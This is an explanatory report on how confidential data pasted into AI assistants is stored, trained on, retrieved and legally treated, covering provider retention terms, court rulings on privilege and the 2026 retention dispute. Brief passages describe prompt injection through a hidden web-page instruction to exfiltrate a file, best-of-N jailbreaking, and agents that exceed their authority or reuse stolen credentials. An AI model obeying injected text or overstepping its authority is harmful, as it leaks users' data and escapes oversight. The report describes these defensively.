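# What happens when confidential data enters the training and memory of AI systems

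## Where confidential data goes when it enters an AI system

Confidential data is information whose holder restricts who may see it, by contract, law or internal policy. Examples include source code, client records, unannounced prices and passwords. Employees now put such data into AI assistants for routine tasks such as summarizing a contract or fixing a program. The provider, the company that runs the AI service, receives whatever they send. The data can then reach several separate stores, which differ in who can open them, how long they last and whether anyone can delete their contents.

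The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as text, into an output. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system. When someone enters confidential data into a system, most of the storage happens in the components around the model.

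One example will serve throughout. An engineer at a software company has a configuration file that makes a billing program crash. The file contains a customer's name and private price list, along with a database password. The engineer pastes the whole file into an assistant and asks what is wrong. The assistant points out a missing comma, and the engineer closes the window.

### The conversation and the provider's copies

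The file first enters the context window, which is the text a model can process at one time. The window also holds the engineer's question, the earlier turns of the conversation and any standing instructions from the provider. The window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, holds roughly 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer. While the file is in the window, the model can repeat the password exactly without having been trained on it.

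Text stays in the window until the conversation ends, or until the software trims it from a long exchange to make room. Encrypted intermediate calculations can remain a little longer. According to OpenAI's data guide for developers who connect their own software to its models, the company caches them for at most 24 hours on the machines that run the model. But if the service has saved the chat, it loads the file into the window again when the engineer reopens the conversation a week later.

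The saved chat is an example of retention, which means storing prompts and outputs after the service has answered. Users can see only some of what a provider retains. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for legal or security reasons. An engineer who uploads the file instead of pasting it may create a second copy in a file library, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy.

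Besides the history that users can see, providers keep logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of developers' traffic for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses. Some customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's commitment not to store their prompts and outputs after processing them. Even then, some features, such as saved conversation threads and searchable file stores, still store data when a customer uses them because they can't work without it. Courts can also override the normal retention schedule, as OpenAI had to explain to its users after an order in The New York Times's lawsuit against it.

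People also read some conversations with AI systems. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers, including contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats to rate answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before contractors see them. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their chat history.

That disconnection protects the engineer more than the customer, because it removes the link to the account that sent the file but leaves the customer's name and prices in the text. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic says it also uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive content in the chats it trains on. It still advises people to think before sharing passwords or confidential business documents.

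Access rules vary by provider. Anthropic bars employees from reading consumer chats by default, except when a user agrees to share feedback or when they are enforcing its usage policy. OpenAI lets authorized staff and contractors view consumer content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or troubleshoot, handle legal matters, and improve models if the user has not opted out. The engineer will probably never learn whether anyone read the file.

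### The training set and the weights

A training set is a collection of examples from which a model learns. The pasted file enters one only if somebody selects the conversation for training, so a developer can retain the file without training on it. This selection is common on consumer accounts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that the training data may include uploaded files. Developers usually don't train on chats from business accounts by default.

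A copy in a training set can outlast the chat it came from. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep de-identified data for up to five years if a consumer allows training. If that consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic will not use it to train future models, but the deletion does not affect training runs already under way or models already trained.

A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly, so that words like "right" or "around" become more probable. It repeats this across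 millions of sentences. After training, the model runs on the weights alone, so the developer could delete the sentences without changing the model's output.

OpenAI infers from this that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. That is fair if a "copy" means a file that someone could open and read, but the weights might still reproduce the database password when given the right prompt. Memorization means that a particular piece of training data is stored, in some form, in a model's weights.

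Developers train in stages, and confidential data can enter at more than one of them:

- **Pretraining** is the long first stage. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly from broad sources such as the web, over weeks or months, and acquires general patterns of language and fact. If a colleague had published the configuration file by accident on a public website, it could enter here.
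- **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller, often private, dataset. A provider may fine-tune on users' chats. The engineer's own employer may also fine-tune a model on its support tickets, and so put the customer's prices into the weights without any decision by the provider.
- **Training on human feedback** uses people's judgments of a model's answers. Raters mark which responses they prefer, and the software adjusts the weights to make similar responses more likely. The chat supplies the situation and the raters supply the signal, so the pasted file is not itself a passage for the model to imitate. An answer that quotes the file is another matter, since a good rating would make that answer more likely.

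None of these stages runs while the engineer is chatting. Using a trained model is a separate process, called inference, in which the computer calculates an answer from the weights and the text in the context window without changing the weights. As Transformer explains, the weights of a leading model stay frozen once the developer deploys it, even if a user praises an answer. If the assistant quotes the password ten minutes after the engineer pasted it, the password came from the context window. A stranger using the same model at that moment gets answers from the same weights, which the engineer's file has not affected.

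However, the interval between a chat and the next training run can be short. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding-tool company Cursor trains its Composer model on live use. In a cycle of about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into scores, recalculates all the weights, tests the result and releases it. Each released version stays fixed while people use it, but somebody who pastes in a file in the morning could by evening be using weights that the morning's sessions helped to set. It is unclear how much the new weights absorb from any single file, since the scores reward successful edits rather than recall of text.

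Some designs would narrow the gap further. Transformer describes Titans, a Google research architecture in which a small memory module changes its own weights during use while the main model stays fixed. The start-up Engram, profiled in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, aims to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. "The model does not learn from your chat" is therefore true of today's mainstream assistants but could be false for a future product.

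Confidential data is hardest for an organization to manage when it is in a model's weights. Nobody can search the weights for a customer's name as they would a document, but anyone with access to the model can prompt it and see what it outputs. The data stays for as long as someone runs a copy of the model, and a developer that has published the weights for download can't recall them. Because there is no separate record to delete, the developer can retrain the model without the data or try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used.

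### Retrieval, memory and agents

An assistant can also reveal confidential data that no model was trained on. This usually happens through retrieval, in which the system fetches stored documents or notes when someone asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Many organizations index their own files for this purpose. The indexing software typically splits each document into passages and computes a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning, so a question about discounts can find a price list that doesn't contain the word.

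Suppose the engineer saves the configuration file in a shared folder that the company's assistant indexes. A new salesperson asks what the customer pays, and the system fetches the passage and answers. If the system doesn't check the salesperson's permissions before it fetches, it may reveal a price the salesperson isn't allowed to see. The file stays available until someone deletes it from both the folder and the index. OpenAI, for example, keeps the file indexes that developers build on its platform until the developers delete them.

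Persistent memory applies the same technique to notes about a user or task, which an assistant or agent stores outside its weights and reuses in later sessions. For example, an assistant might note from the debugging chat that the engineer maintains billing for this customer. The engineer can usually inspect such notes, though not always all of them. The service can place the notes in the context window of any later conversation, including one on a different subject.

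According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chat history, so deleting one may leave the other in place. To remove the information completely, the user has to delete it from both, as well as from the memory summary, the file library and any connected apps that contain it. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring up the information but doesn't delete it from any of these sources.

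The remaining copies are outside the AI service. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, files, browsers and code. If the engineer had asked an agent to repair the file and tell the team, it might have saved a corrected version in the code repository, opened a ticket that quoted the faulty lines and emailed a summary to six people. The repository, ticket system and mail server each have their own readers and backups, and deleting the data in the AI service doesn't remove it from any of them. OpenAI tells developers that data a model sends to an outside tool server falls under that server's retention policy.

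When ChatGPT uses data from a connected app, that data becomes part of the conversation, and OpenAI notes that disconnecting the app does not remove it. An organization's retention settings may also not apply to its AI agents. Enterprise customers can limit how long Anthropic keeps chats, projects and artifacts (the documents and programs that Claude produces), but those limits do not cover Anthropic's managed agents or cloud coding sessions.

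Outsiders can also use agents to obtain confidential data. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI system reads, and the system treats that text as instructions. While looking up the error message, the engineer's agent might open a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the configuration file to an outside address. The engineer's request and the hidden instruction are both text in the same context window, and the model may act on either.

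### Four questions to ask separately

When an organization discovers that the engineer pasted the file, people tend to ask whether "the AI has our data". This combines four questions that can have different answers.

Confidential data has been disclosed once the AI provider receives it. Deleting the data later doesn't change that, and neither does a promise not to train on it. Whether the disclosure broke a contract or ended the information's legal protection depends on the terms between the parties.

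Under zero data retention, the provider may not keep the data, even though it was disclosed. On an ordinary account, the provider usually keeps it for a time. The organization has to ask about each store, because the chat, the log, the reviewed copy and the saved memory are kept for different lengths of time.

A model can learn a file's contents only if the file entered a training run. A provider can store a chat for years without training a model on it, or delete a chat that a model has already been trained on.

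*Can someone else get it?* This depends on access, and the other three answers don't settle it. A model trained on the price list may never reproduce it, but the company's own assistant may show the list to a colleague who asks, even without having been trained on it.

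## Whether submitting data to an AI service ends its confidentiality

When the engineer pasted the billing file into an assistant, the company disclosed a customer's prices to the provider. Even if no competitor or other outsider ever sees the file, the company can still lose legal protection for it, because some kinds of protection depend on how the holder treats information as well as on who reads it.

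A 2026 criminal case shows that conversations with an AI service can lack legal protection even when the service has not leaked them. FBI agents searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. No leak at Anthropic was involved, but Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read the documents, partly because Heppner could not reasonably have expected Anthropic to keep the conversations confidential.

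The general argument that submission ends confidentiality has four steps:

1. The law protects a secret only while its holder takes reasonable measures to guard it, or shares it only within a confidential relationship, such as that between client and lawyer.
2. An AI provider is a third party, outside the holder's organization and outside any such relationship.
3. The provider's terms may allow it to store what it receives, let staff read it, train on it or pass it to others.
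4. A holder who submits a secret on those terms has therefore failed to guard it and may lose the protection.

### Trade secrets

Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* summarizes the US federal definition of a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A leak threatens the first condition, since competitors who have read a price list know the prices. Disclosure to an AI provider threatens the second, even though competitors learn nothing from a copy in the provider's logs, because a court may ask why the owner let the provider have the information.

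An owner can share a secret without ending its confidentiality. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a case in which a federal appeals court accepted, at an early stage, that a software owner had taken reasonable measures by having its employees sign confidentiality agreements. The court said that what counts as reasonable depends on the nature of the secret and its context. For an AI provider, then, the key factor is whether it has a duty to keep the secret.

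Rebecca Trinidad sued OpenAI, without a lawyer, for misappropriating frameworks for AI development that she had created while using ChatGPT. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed her complaint with prejudice, so she cannot file it again. She had disclosed her secret "to others under no obligation to protect" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls this the first decision to directly address whether submitting data to an AI service ends its confidentiality.

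Trinidad's case is a weak precedent for most companies. No lawyer argued Trinidad's side, and the material originated in the chats. The court also relied on the provider having no duty of confidentiality, so its reasoning might not apply to a provider that had promised confidentiality by contract. Reinhart's *Trade Secrets and Generative AI* suggests that a court may extend the reasoning in Heppner's case to companies that enter trade secrets into public tools, but this is a law firm's prediction.

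The engineer's employer could also argue that its measures were reasonable even if the engineer ignored them. A company that had banned this kind of pasting and supplied an approved tool would have a stronger argument than one that knew employees did it and took no action. The dispute might arise only years later, when the company sues a former salesperson for taking the price list to a competitor. The salesperson may never have used the AI service but could still cite the chat as evidence that the company had not protected the list.

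### Legal privilege and work product

Two US doctrines keep legal material from an opponent, and disclosure affects them differently. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and a client who shares them with an outsider generally waives the privilege. The work-product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for litigation. This protection usually survives disclosure unless the material goes to an adversary or becomes likely to reach one.

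Heppner wrote the Claude documents after learning that he was the target of an investigation. They set out possible defenses, and he later gave them to his lawyers, who had not asked for them. Rakoff rejected the claim of privilege on three grounds:

- **No lawyer took part.** Claude is not an attorney, and this was enough to defeat the claim.
- **The conversations were not confidential.** Anthropic's privacy policy at the time said that the company used chats for training, and it reserved a right to disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
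- **Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude.** Rakoff thought this a closer question, and suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it.

The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect their strategy. A stricter confidentiality contract with Anthropic would therefore not have saved either claim. More importantly for companies, Rakoff added that even if Heppner had typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. If an employee pastes a lawyer's memo into a consumer chatbot, an opponent could make the same argument, although the company could reply that the employee had no authority to waive its privilege.

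Other courts have protected AI chats as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti held in February 2026 that a self-represented plaintiff had not waived protection by using ChatGPT. Patti called such programs "tools, not persons" (quoted in eDiscovery Today, *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI*, 2026). In March, Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado case with another self-represented plaintiff. Fischer (2026) then followed that reasoning in *Assini v Hayward*, a New York state court case, and quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs.

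A Texas judge reached a similar result in June after privately reviewing a company executive's ChatGPT conversations. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge rejected the argument that a non-lawyer who shares information with ChatGPT necessarily waives work-product protection. But in Massachusetts, a businessman lost a similar claim. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* reports that his romantic partner uploaded deal documents to ChatGPT to draft a reply to a default notice. He had a lawyer for the deal, but neither of them consulted a lawyer about the reply.

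Much of this conflict is about who prepared the material. The plaintiffs in Michigan and Colorado and the New York defendant represented themselves, while Heppner and the Massachusetts businessman had lawyers but bypassed them. Dominguez Braswell distinguished Heppner's case partly for this reason and partly because it was criminal. But the judges also disagree about confidentiality. Rakoff thought Anthropic's terms left no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, whereas Dominguez Braswell found it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy from a service known to collect and store what users type.

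The favorable rulings also have limits. In the Michigan case, Patti did not decide whether attorney-client privilege applied, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* notes. These decisions all come from trial courts, and none binds the others. No appeals court appears to have reviewed Rakoff's ruling.

### The comparison with email and cloud storage

If passing information through a third party ended its confidentiality, companies would have few secrets left, because they routinely keep their mail and documents on other companies' servers. Dominguez Braswell made this reply in the Colorado case, asking whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all confidentiality. She cited an appeals court ruling that people reasonably expect privacy in stored email, and a Supreme Court ruling that this expectation can remain even when a third party holds the information.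 Both cases concern government searches, so she used them only for the general principle.

A closer parallel is a lawyer's use of legal research databases such as Westlaw and Lexis. According to Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026), a lawyer's searches can reveal strategy, but courts did not treat them as waiving privilege merely because another company's computers processed them.

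These comparisons count strongly against the claim that a third party's involvement is enough by itself to end confidentiality. Even Rakoff's finding on confidentiality relied on Anthropic's privacy policy as well as on its being a third party. The comparisons are weaker against the claim about terms, because a storage company holds a document mainly so that the customer can get it back, whereas a consumer AI provider may also use a chat to improve a model that it offers to everyone. If an enterprise contract rules out that use and unnecessary disclosure to others, the AI service becomes much more like cloud storage.

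The comparison is also weak on privilege, because an email to a lawyer reaches a lawyer, while in a chat only software replies. Rakoff observed that using a cloud word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that privilege requires a trusting relationship between people. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that builds AI for courts, criticized the ruling in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*. NDNY-FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling. A client who uses an assistant to prepare questions for a lawyer has told nobody if the assistant is like a notepad, but has confided in an outsider if it is more like a conversation partner.

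### Secrets that belong to someone else

A person who wins protection for their own chats does not gain the right to upload other people's documents. Courts often issue protective orders, which restrict what each side in a lawsuit may do with the other's confidential material. *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (Berman, 2025) reports that an earlier order in the Michigan case had barred documents marked confidential from being uploaded to any AI platform. The Texas judge who protected the executive's chats also ordered him to identify every document from the lawsuit that he had put into ChatGPT, according to *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (ACEDS, 2026).

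Agents make it harder to say when someone has submitted a document. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes Airbnb's trademark case against Alan Tillman, who represented himself. The protective order required anyone who intended to submit confidential material to an AI tool to certify first, in writing, that they could delete it from the tool, that unauthorized people could not reach it and that the environment was secure. Tillman gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to a folder on his own computer that held Airbnb's confidential files, and argued that he had uploaded nothing.

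On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access counted as submission. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay some of its legal expenses, but refused to ban AI from the whole case. Airbnb did not have to prove a leak, because Tillman had broken the order by granting access without the certificate.

The engineer's company may be in a similar position. If it promised the customer that it would keep the prices confidential and not share them with outside services, pasting the file broke that promise at once. The company could not defend itself by citing a court's view that the engineer's own notes are private.

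### Consumer accounts, enterprise contracts and self-hosted models

The argument that submitting data forfeits its confidentiality is strongest for consumer accounts, whose terms often let the provider use the data in several ways. Turning off training weakens that argument, but Judge Rakoff relied on the provider's right to disclose chats as well as on training.

An enterprise contract with a no-training clause removes one objection. However, the clause does not by itself oblige the provider to keep the data confidential. The order that Dominguez Braswell wrote for the Colorado case shows what a fuller contract might contain. It bars both sides from entering confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract meets these conditions:

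- The provider may not store or use inputs to train or improve its model.
- It may not disclose inputs to third parties except where the service requires it, and those third parties must accept equally strict duties.
- It must let the user remove or delete all the confidential information on request.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms. The plaintiff had proposed a looser rule based on a "secure, closed-circuit environment" and a ban on training and human review. Dominguez Braswell thought the closed-circuit requirement mostly addressed unauthorized access, a leakage risk, and left out other risks of giving data to the provider. She acknowledged that her version would exclude most free or cheap AI tools and so put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

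Paying for a business account does not guarantee that a user can meet such conditions. Tillman said that his ChatGPT account had been at the Business level or higher throughout the case, but that he could not certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked. When the National Law Review discussed the early rulings, it was still undecided whether privilege protects what a company submits to an enterprise service on its lawyers' instructions. Such a company would avoid two of the facts that counted against Heppner, who used a service under consumer terms and without a lawyer's direction.

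The argument fails at its second step for a self-hosted model, which an organization runs on machines it controls, because no outside provider receives the data. Tillman's setup was different because his program was tied to an OpenAI account, even though his files were local. A company that runs a model on rented cloud servers involves a third party, but it is in much the same position as any other cloud customer.

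A company that hosts its own model can put a lawyer's memo into it without the memo leaving the company, though it still has to limit which employees can see the memo there. Self-hosting does not make an employee's request for legal advice privileged, because the employee is still not talking to a lawyer. Under Rakoff's approach, the model's answers would not be work product either unless a lawyer had requested them.

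### Personal data

Data-protection law, by contrast, does not depend on secrecy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people even if it is public, so submitting such information to an AI service cannot end the protection. In the engineer's file, the customer's name is personal data if the customer is an individual, but a price list for a large corporation usually is not.

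The provider's role matters most. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles it for a controller, under a contract and on the controller's instructions. A provider that trains its own models on chats does so for its own purpose, so it is an independent controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor. The employer then needs a legal basis for handing over the data, and the provider needs one for using it.

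On a consumer account, the provider is normally a controller. Enterprise contracts usually make it a processor, although it may remain a controller for limited purposes such as investigating abuse. If the employer hosts the model itself, there is no separate recipient, but the employer still needs a legal basis for using the data in this way. The employer could therefore break data-protection law if the engineer pastes in a customer's data even once, although the data would keep all its legal protection.

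## What providers keep and what they train on

When an employee pastes a file into an AI system, the protection the company retains depends heavily on the provider's terms. Customers tend to treat three promises as one: "we do not train on it", "we do not keep it" and "no person can read it". A provider can make any of these promises without making the others.

OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API (the interface that lets other companies' software call its models) since March 1, 2023, unless a customer opts in. By default, it still keeps abuse-monitoring logs of that traffic. If a consumer allows it, Anthropic may train Claude on a chat that none of its employees has opened. Even if a customer has zero data retention, a person may see some of their material, because OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any flagged image for human review.

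### Consumer accounts

King and colleagues compared the consumer terms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. They began with each company's main privacy policy, followed its links to anything that governed the chatbot, and opened new accounts to collect the policies users see at sign-up. This gave them 28 documents, six from OpenAI. They labeled the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's labels.

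The evidence for their main finding, that all six companies appear to train on chats by default, is stronger for some companies than for others. Anthropic still required explicit permission when the researchers collected the policies, but they counted it because the company announced a change before they published. Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window about using conversations to improve its AI models. Their comparison table lists Amazon's practice as "Not Specified". Privacy policies also show only what a company allows itself to do, not how many chats it selects.

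Google, OpenAI and Amazon said in their terms that they might train on files users upload, while Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files. Microsoft also said it removed names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. That would have only partly protected the engineer's customer, because the price list would have remained. OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out of training, but Meta offered no clear way to do so. Google told users, "Please don't enter confidential information in your conversations."

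Anthropic's change came in August 2025, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the change as giving users a choice. New users chose a setting when they signed up, and existing users saw a pop-up window. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* advised people to switch off "Help improve Claude" in that window before clicking "Accept". The setting was therefore on by default, and anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing it agreed to let Anthropic train on their chats.

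Anthropic had originally planned for the new policy to take effect on September 28, 2025, but existing users could put off the decision until October 8. After that, they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude. Anthropic can fairly say that it asked everyone, but the design favored allowing training, which is why King and colleagues class it as training by default.

Anthropic's retention period stays at 30 days for users who refuse training and is five years for those who allow it. The five-year period covers new chats, old chats that the user resumes, and feedback on Claude's answers.

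Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API were exempt from the change. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, follows the terms of the account the user signs in with. An engineer who uses a personal subscription to fix their employer's billing program may put that code into a training set, even if the employer's business contract forbids training.

### Business accounts and zero data retention

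King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which providers don't train on paying organizations' data by default, while consumers either have to request that protection or can't get it. Business customers usually have to negotiate data retention separately.

OpenAI offers API customers two data retention controls, both of which require its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse logs, with rare exceptions for images and files, but customers can still use features that store data. Zero data retention excludes the same content from the logs and also disables the setting that saves responses for later use. It has never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

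OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for a particular model from an approved customer after written notice, and it describes two replacements. Under the first, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under the second, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep and read content that its software flags as a possible violation. It can impose Safety Retention when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. Neither arrangement permits training by default, but customers with the same no-training promise can differ on whether anyone may read their prompts.

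The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over both the training of its models and their answers, and the court issued an order that overrode OpenAI's normal retention schedule. According to *OpenAI Retention And Safety Pressures* (2026), a digest of news coverage, the order required OpenAI to keep all output logs, including conversations users had deleted. OpenAI objected that keeping logs indefinitely created privacy, security and regulatory problems.

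OpenAI later told users that its continuing duty under the order had ended on September 26, 2025, although it still held some chats saved while the order applied. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention. When ordinary users deleted a chat during those months, it disappeared from their view but stayed in OpenAI's storage. This did not break OpenAI's terms, which allow it to keep data when the law requires.

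### The 2026 dispute over retention

In 2026 the main conflict over retention concerned business customers who already had zero data retention (ZDR). On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, and required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs on every platform that offered them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode earlier ZDR agreements. Customers could keep ZDR on older models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under the rule, which by November included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

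Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security researcher might ask either question. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't connect the two. Keeping a risk score for each request wouldn't help much either, since each would probably score low.

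Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. The series is plainly an attack, even though a single variation may look like a badly worded question. Similarly, a thief using a customer's stolen password may send ordinary requests, and the theft can be detected only by comparing them with the customer's usual activity.

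Under the rule, no Anthropic employee could read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open content in controlled circumstances, such as when automated systems had flagged it. Each access was recorded in a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

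Many customers objected anyway. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser to companies who described an "almost allergic reaction". Anthropic had acknowledged in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports the most specific objections from customers. A company that lets another vendor store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Some regulated companies also have rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports, and under those rules even a trained Anthropic reviewer is unauthorized. According to Anthropic, these customers generally accepted the security case for keeping records but objected to Anthropic keeping them.

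OpenAI responded on August 19 with a preview of Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the company was already testing it with early customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The customer's prompts and responses go into storage on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
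2. Automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse. They also look for agents that exceed their authority, for example by continuing after a user has told them to stop.
3. If the systems find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records, and can choose to share some of them in an appeal.

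By late November, OpenAI's developer guide listed Private Safety Processing as an option for ZDR customers who set up their own storage.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. A customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, while Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic. The software checks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen passwords. It sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate.

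Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, as saying, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." But customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company that enables only one gets only part of the protection.

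Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use ZDR with the Fable models but reserved the right to end this arrangement. The first customers had EFS by November 24, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). The next day, Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported that EFS was in public beta, with support for Microsoft's platform still to come. When the software detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data stays within its environment.

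| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who controls the keys | What the AI provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic, or with the cloud service that supplies Claude | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own keys | Content, through a controlled and logged review |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | On infrastructure the customer controls | The customer | An alert's category and severity |
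| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | On OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer | An alert's category and severity |
| EFS with all options enabled | In the customer's cloud account | The customer | No conversation content |

"Zero data retention" used to mean that nobody had to store prompts after the service answered. Both new systems require someone to store them, and The Stack points out that EFS records must be open to Anthropic's monitoring software. The engineer's company would gain control over who reads the billing file, but it would also have another copy to protect, which an opponent in a lawsuit could request.

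EFS weakens the case for the June rule in its original form, because it lets Anthropic's software compare requests over time without Anthropic holding the records. But the provider's own reviewers can no longer check whether a warning is a false alarm, and the warning goes to the customer even when the customer is the one misusing the model. It is also unclear how well the new systems would detect an attacker who spreads the work across accounts at several companies, since each company's records would be stored separately. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and reused stolen credentials in later sessions. That supports the argument for comparing sessions, but neither company's announcement gives figures for how much more misuse this detects than checking requests one at a time.

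### Whether providers gain know-how without training

Some business leaders argue that promises about training and retention don't address a larger loss. In July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that companies pay for AI with money and then also give up the knowledge they reveal to make it useful. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his explanation that models learn from the "exhaust" of use: the prompts people write, the tools agents use and, above all, the corrections people make. If the engineer rejects the assistant's repair and explains how the company really calculates discounts, that explanation may be worth more than the file.

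Nadella calls this a reverse information paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that buyers can't judge a piece of information until they see it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents partly solve this by letting inventors disclose an idea without giving it away. With AI, the buyer has to disclose information, and Nadella wrote that the solution "requires more than data protection", according to PPC Land.

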